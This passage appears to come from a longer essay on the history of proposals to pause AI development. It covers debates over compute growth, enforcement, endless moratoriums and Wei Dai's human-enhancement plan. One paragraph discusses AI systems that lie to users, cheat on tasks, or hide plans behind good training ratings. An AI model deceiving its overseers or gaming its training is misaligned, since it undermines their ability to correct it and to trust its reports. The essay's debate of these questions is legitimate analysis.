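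As evidence, she cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, which she called the last "pause". Safety researchers then had no general system to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy on LessWrong and ran small experiments. She thought they achieved very little and may have spread misleading ideas. Her main example was MIRI, whose leaders have said that their research failed.

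AI safety research did achieve little in those years, but the lack of capable models may not be the reason. Very few people worked in the field, and they might have achieved little even with excellent models to study. The years since then provide a partial test, because the field has had both more people and much better models. Belrose can point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. This method turned language models that were hard to direct into useful assistants. By contrast, *Have we already lost*, a LessWrong post from 2026, concluded that ambitious technical safety research had largely not produced useful results. Capable models have clearly helped people control models of about the same capability, but the two sides disagree about whether that will carry over to a superintelligence.

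The objection also gets weaker the later a pause begins. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing systems, and nobody proposes to destroy them all, so a pause that began today would leave researchers with much better models than GPT-4.

Wei Dai's pause is less vulnerable to this argument than the others because it would mainly produce more capable people, which geneticists can work on without a stronger AI. But the enhanced researchers would face Belrose's problem once they grew up. If nobody can learn to align advanced systems without building them, the researchers would have to end the pause, at least for themselves, before they could test their ideas. And if researchers are held back by a lack of experience, extra intelligence will help them less than Wei Dai expected.

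Belrose also questioned whether alignment is hard. She calls AIs "white boxes" because engineers can read and change every number inside them, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training adjusts those numbers directly. If a system were secretly planning to kill people, she argues, training would almost certainly make the plan less likely, because the plan does not improve the ratings the system receives. If she is right, alignment may be easy enough that there is no need to wait for geniuses.

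Scher and colleagues see less value in that access. Engineers can read the numbers but mostly can't tell what they mean, and current systems still sometimes lie to users or cheat on their tasks despite developers' efforts. Yudkowsky's mannequin objection to Hibbard also applies here. If two systems behave identically in training, one because it cares about people and the other because it wants high ratings, they get the same ratings, which therefore provide no basis for changing the second. Belrose replies that training tends to favour the simpler system, and that secret plots are an unnecessary complication. Current models are too weak to settle this claim about which kinds of mind training usually produces.

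### What happens when a pause ends

Belrose also worried that chips would keep improving during a pause. She said their performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, the same money would buy sixteen times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could suddenly train far stronger systems, with no chance to learn from the steps in between.

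This affects a pause for human enhancement more than any other. The factor is about 16,000 over 35 years, the invented figure used earlier for raising a generation of researchers. The 2023 letter would not have stopped work on chips, and Wei Dai did not mention them. The draft treaty restricts chip research, and Yudkowsky wanted to lower the ceiling on computing power as methods improved. Either measure would reduce the sudden jump, but governments would have to keep it in force for decades and then relax it slowly.

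She doubted that real governments would manage anything so careful. She expected some countries to stay out, and the researchers who cared least about safety to move there or work for them remotely. The decision to end the pause would become a political fight with little connection to the state of the research. She also feared that a body powerful enough to enforce a worldwide halt might become a permanent tyranny. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* replied that countries had mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a world dictatorship. That comparison is fair as long as dangerous AI needs scarce chips, as a bomb needs scarce uranium or plutonium, but it becomes weaker as training gets cheaper.

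For more on that danger, Belrose referred readers to Matthew Barnett, who had written about a pause that never ends. Barnett put the chance of such a pause at 10 to 50 per cent, counting any legal restriction that had no fixed end and delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. He gave the example of Germany, which suspended nuclear power for a planned three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident and ended up abandoning it. By contrast, scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombining DNA fairly quickly.

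He expected an AI pause to follow the German example because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe. If the law demanded proof, the pause would continue by default, and the longer it lasted, the more people would fear the jump in ability when it ended.

Barnett thought that maintaining a long pause would probably take a global police state. He estimated that people should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost only about $1 million in 2023. The draft treaty forbids training above that same amount. He estimated that the price of computing halves every two to three years, and cited an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together those rates halve the cost of a given system about every seven months, so a $1 million system would cost $1,000 in less than six years. Governments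 would then have to watch almost everybody to enforce the pause.

Scher and colleagues accept most of this reasoning and conclude that governments should stop the research early, while they need to monitor only a small group. They also think the alternative is worse for freedom, because they expect one to ten people to control any superintelligence that follows orders. This answers the claim that a pause is uniquely dangerous, but it relies on governments giving up their new powers once the danger has passed. The treaty has a review every three years, and a country can leave with twelve months' notice. These provisions make the agreement easier to end, but they don't specify when ending it would be safe.

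Soares pointed out in 2024 that a pause for enhancement at least has a visible milestone. But Barnett's problem remains, because the restrictions would have to stay until the enhanced researchers finished their work, and somebody would then have to decide whether to believe them.

Barnett's list of moratoriums that turned into lasting bans includes those on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit. In a footnote, the Future of Life Institute had listed the same two practices, along with eugenics, as evidence that society can stop a dangerous technology. But Wei Dai had proposed cloning as one of the two main ways to produce the geniuses in his plan. His plan would therefore require persuading governments to keep a new ban on AI for decades while lifting the existing ban on cloning, which many people consider a moral achievement. Embryo selection avoids part of this difficulty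 because it changes no genes, but it is the weaker method.

Barnett also objected to Bostrom's calculation that a tiny reduction in risk would justify a delay of millions of years. If human values are so fragile that an AI could easily miss them, they could also change beyond recognition while people waited. Such change ordinarily hardly matters over a few decades, but it matters more if people spend those decades raising thousands of children for a single purpose and then let those children decide what a superintelligence should value.

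### Influence or rediscovery

Wei Dai later asked on LessWrong why hardly anyone had argued for a pause before 2022. He wrote that for about twenty years the field had been almost completely united in trying to build a safe superintelligence without bothering to coordinate a halt. Apart from his own posts, the closest thing he found was a 2013 essay by Brian Tomasik on international cooperation, though Tomasik suspected that research like MIRI's was more valuable. Wei Dai had used AI tools for part of the search and did not fully trust them when they found nothing.

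Readers suggested others. One named Joy's 2000 *Wired* article. Another remembered a November 2021 discussion in which an anonymous participant told Yudkowsky that his problem sounded like humanity's failure to coordinate. Yudkowsky replied that, at any remotely plausible level of coordination, "we have a technical problem". A third reader suggested an internal MIRI document from 2017 that criticised the conditions under which AI projects worked.

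In 2010, a year before Wei Dai's post, LessWrong commenters defended a ten-year ban and suggested using the time for uploading. Muehlhauser asked AI researchers in 2012 to slow down work on capabilities. Shovelain had written his paper independently. Wei Dai was right that no organisation campaigned for a pause, but the idea came up repeatedly, including among people who were arguing with him at the time.

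One participant explained the silence by three assumptions once common in the field. People did not expect computing power to be scarce, so they saw nothing convenient to restrict. They expected AI to improve so suddenly that the public would never spend several years talking to impressive machines before a superintelligence arrived. And they feared that publicity would spread dangerous ideas. The first two assumptions closely match what Yudkowsky wrote between 2003 and 2008. But someone replied that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had not shared these assumptions, and that more and more people came to agree with him during the 2010s without calling for a pause. The assumptions may explain why MIRI chose not to call for a pause, but not why the rest of the field made the same choice.

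Another participant thought a pause made sense only once there was a race to oppose. The reply was that, before the race, people could have admitted that safety research might fail, discussed how to coordinate a halt, tried to win over leading AI researchers and built organisations ready to campaign when it began. Somebody pointed out that Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* and the Future of Life Institute had done some of this, including recruiting the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

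None of that shows that the proposals since 2023 came from the early ones. Anyone who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone and that nobody knows how to make it safe is likely to think of not building it. One person reached that conclusion after a twelve-week course on AI safety, wrote *What if we just didn't build AGI*, and discovered only while checking the finished essay that people had posted many of the same arguments years before. This shows how easily people can arrive at the general idea without having read Wei Dai.

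The 2023 letter cites older work, including *Superintelligence* and Russell's book *Human Compatible*, but none of the forum posts. Its six-month pause also bears little resemblance to Wei Dai's plan, so there is no need to suppose he inspired it. The company employees could see how fast their systems were improving, which gave them their own reason to worry.

A better sign of influence would be the less obvious part of Wei Dai's argument, that people should hold back AI until they have made themselves more intelligent. MIRI's leaders adopted exactly that position, and they certainly knew his version of it, since both he and Yudkowsky had commented on the draft of Muehlhauser's 2013 post on enhancement. Yet Yudkowsky had been open to enhancement since 2002, and could have reached his later view on his own once MIRI's research had failed. MIRI said it changed course because of that failure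 and the public's reaction to ChatGPT, neither of which Wei Dai could have told anyone about in 2011.
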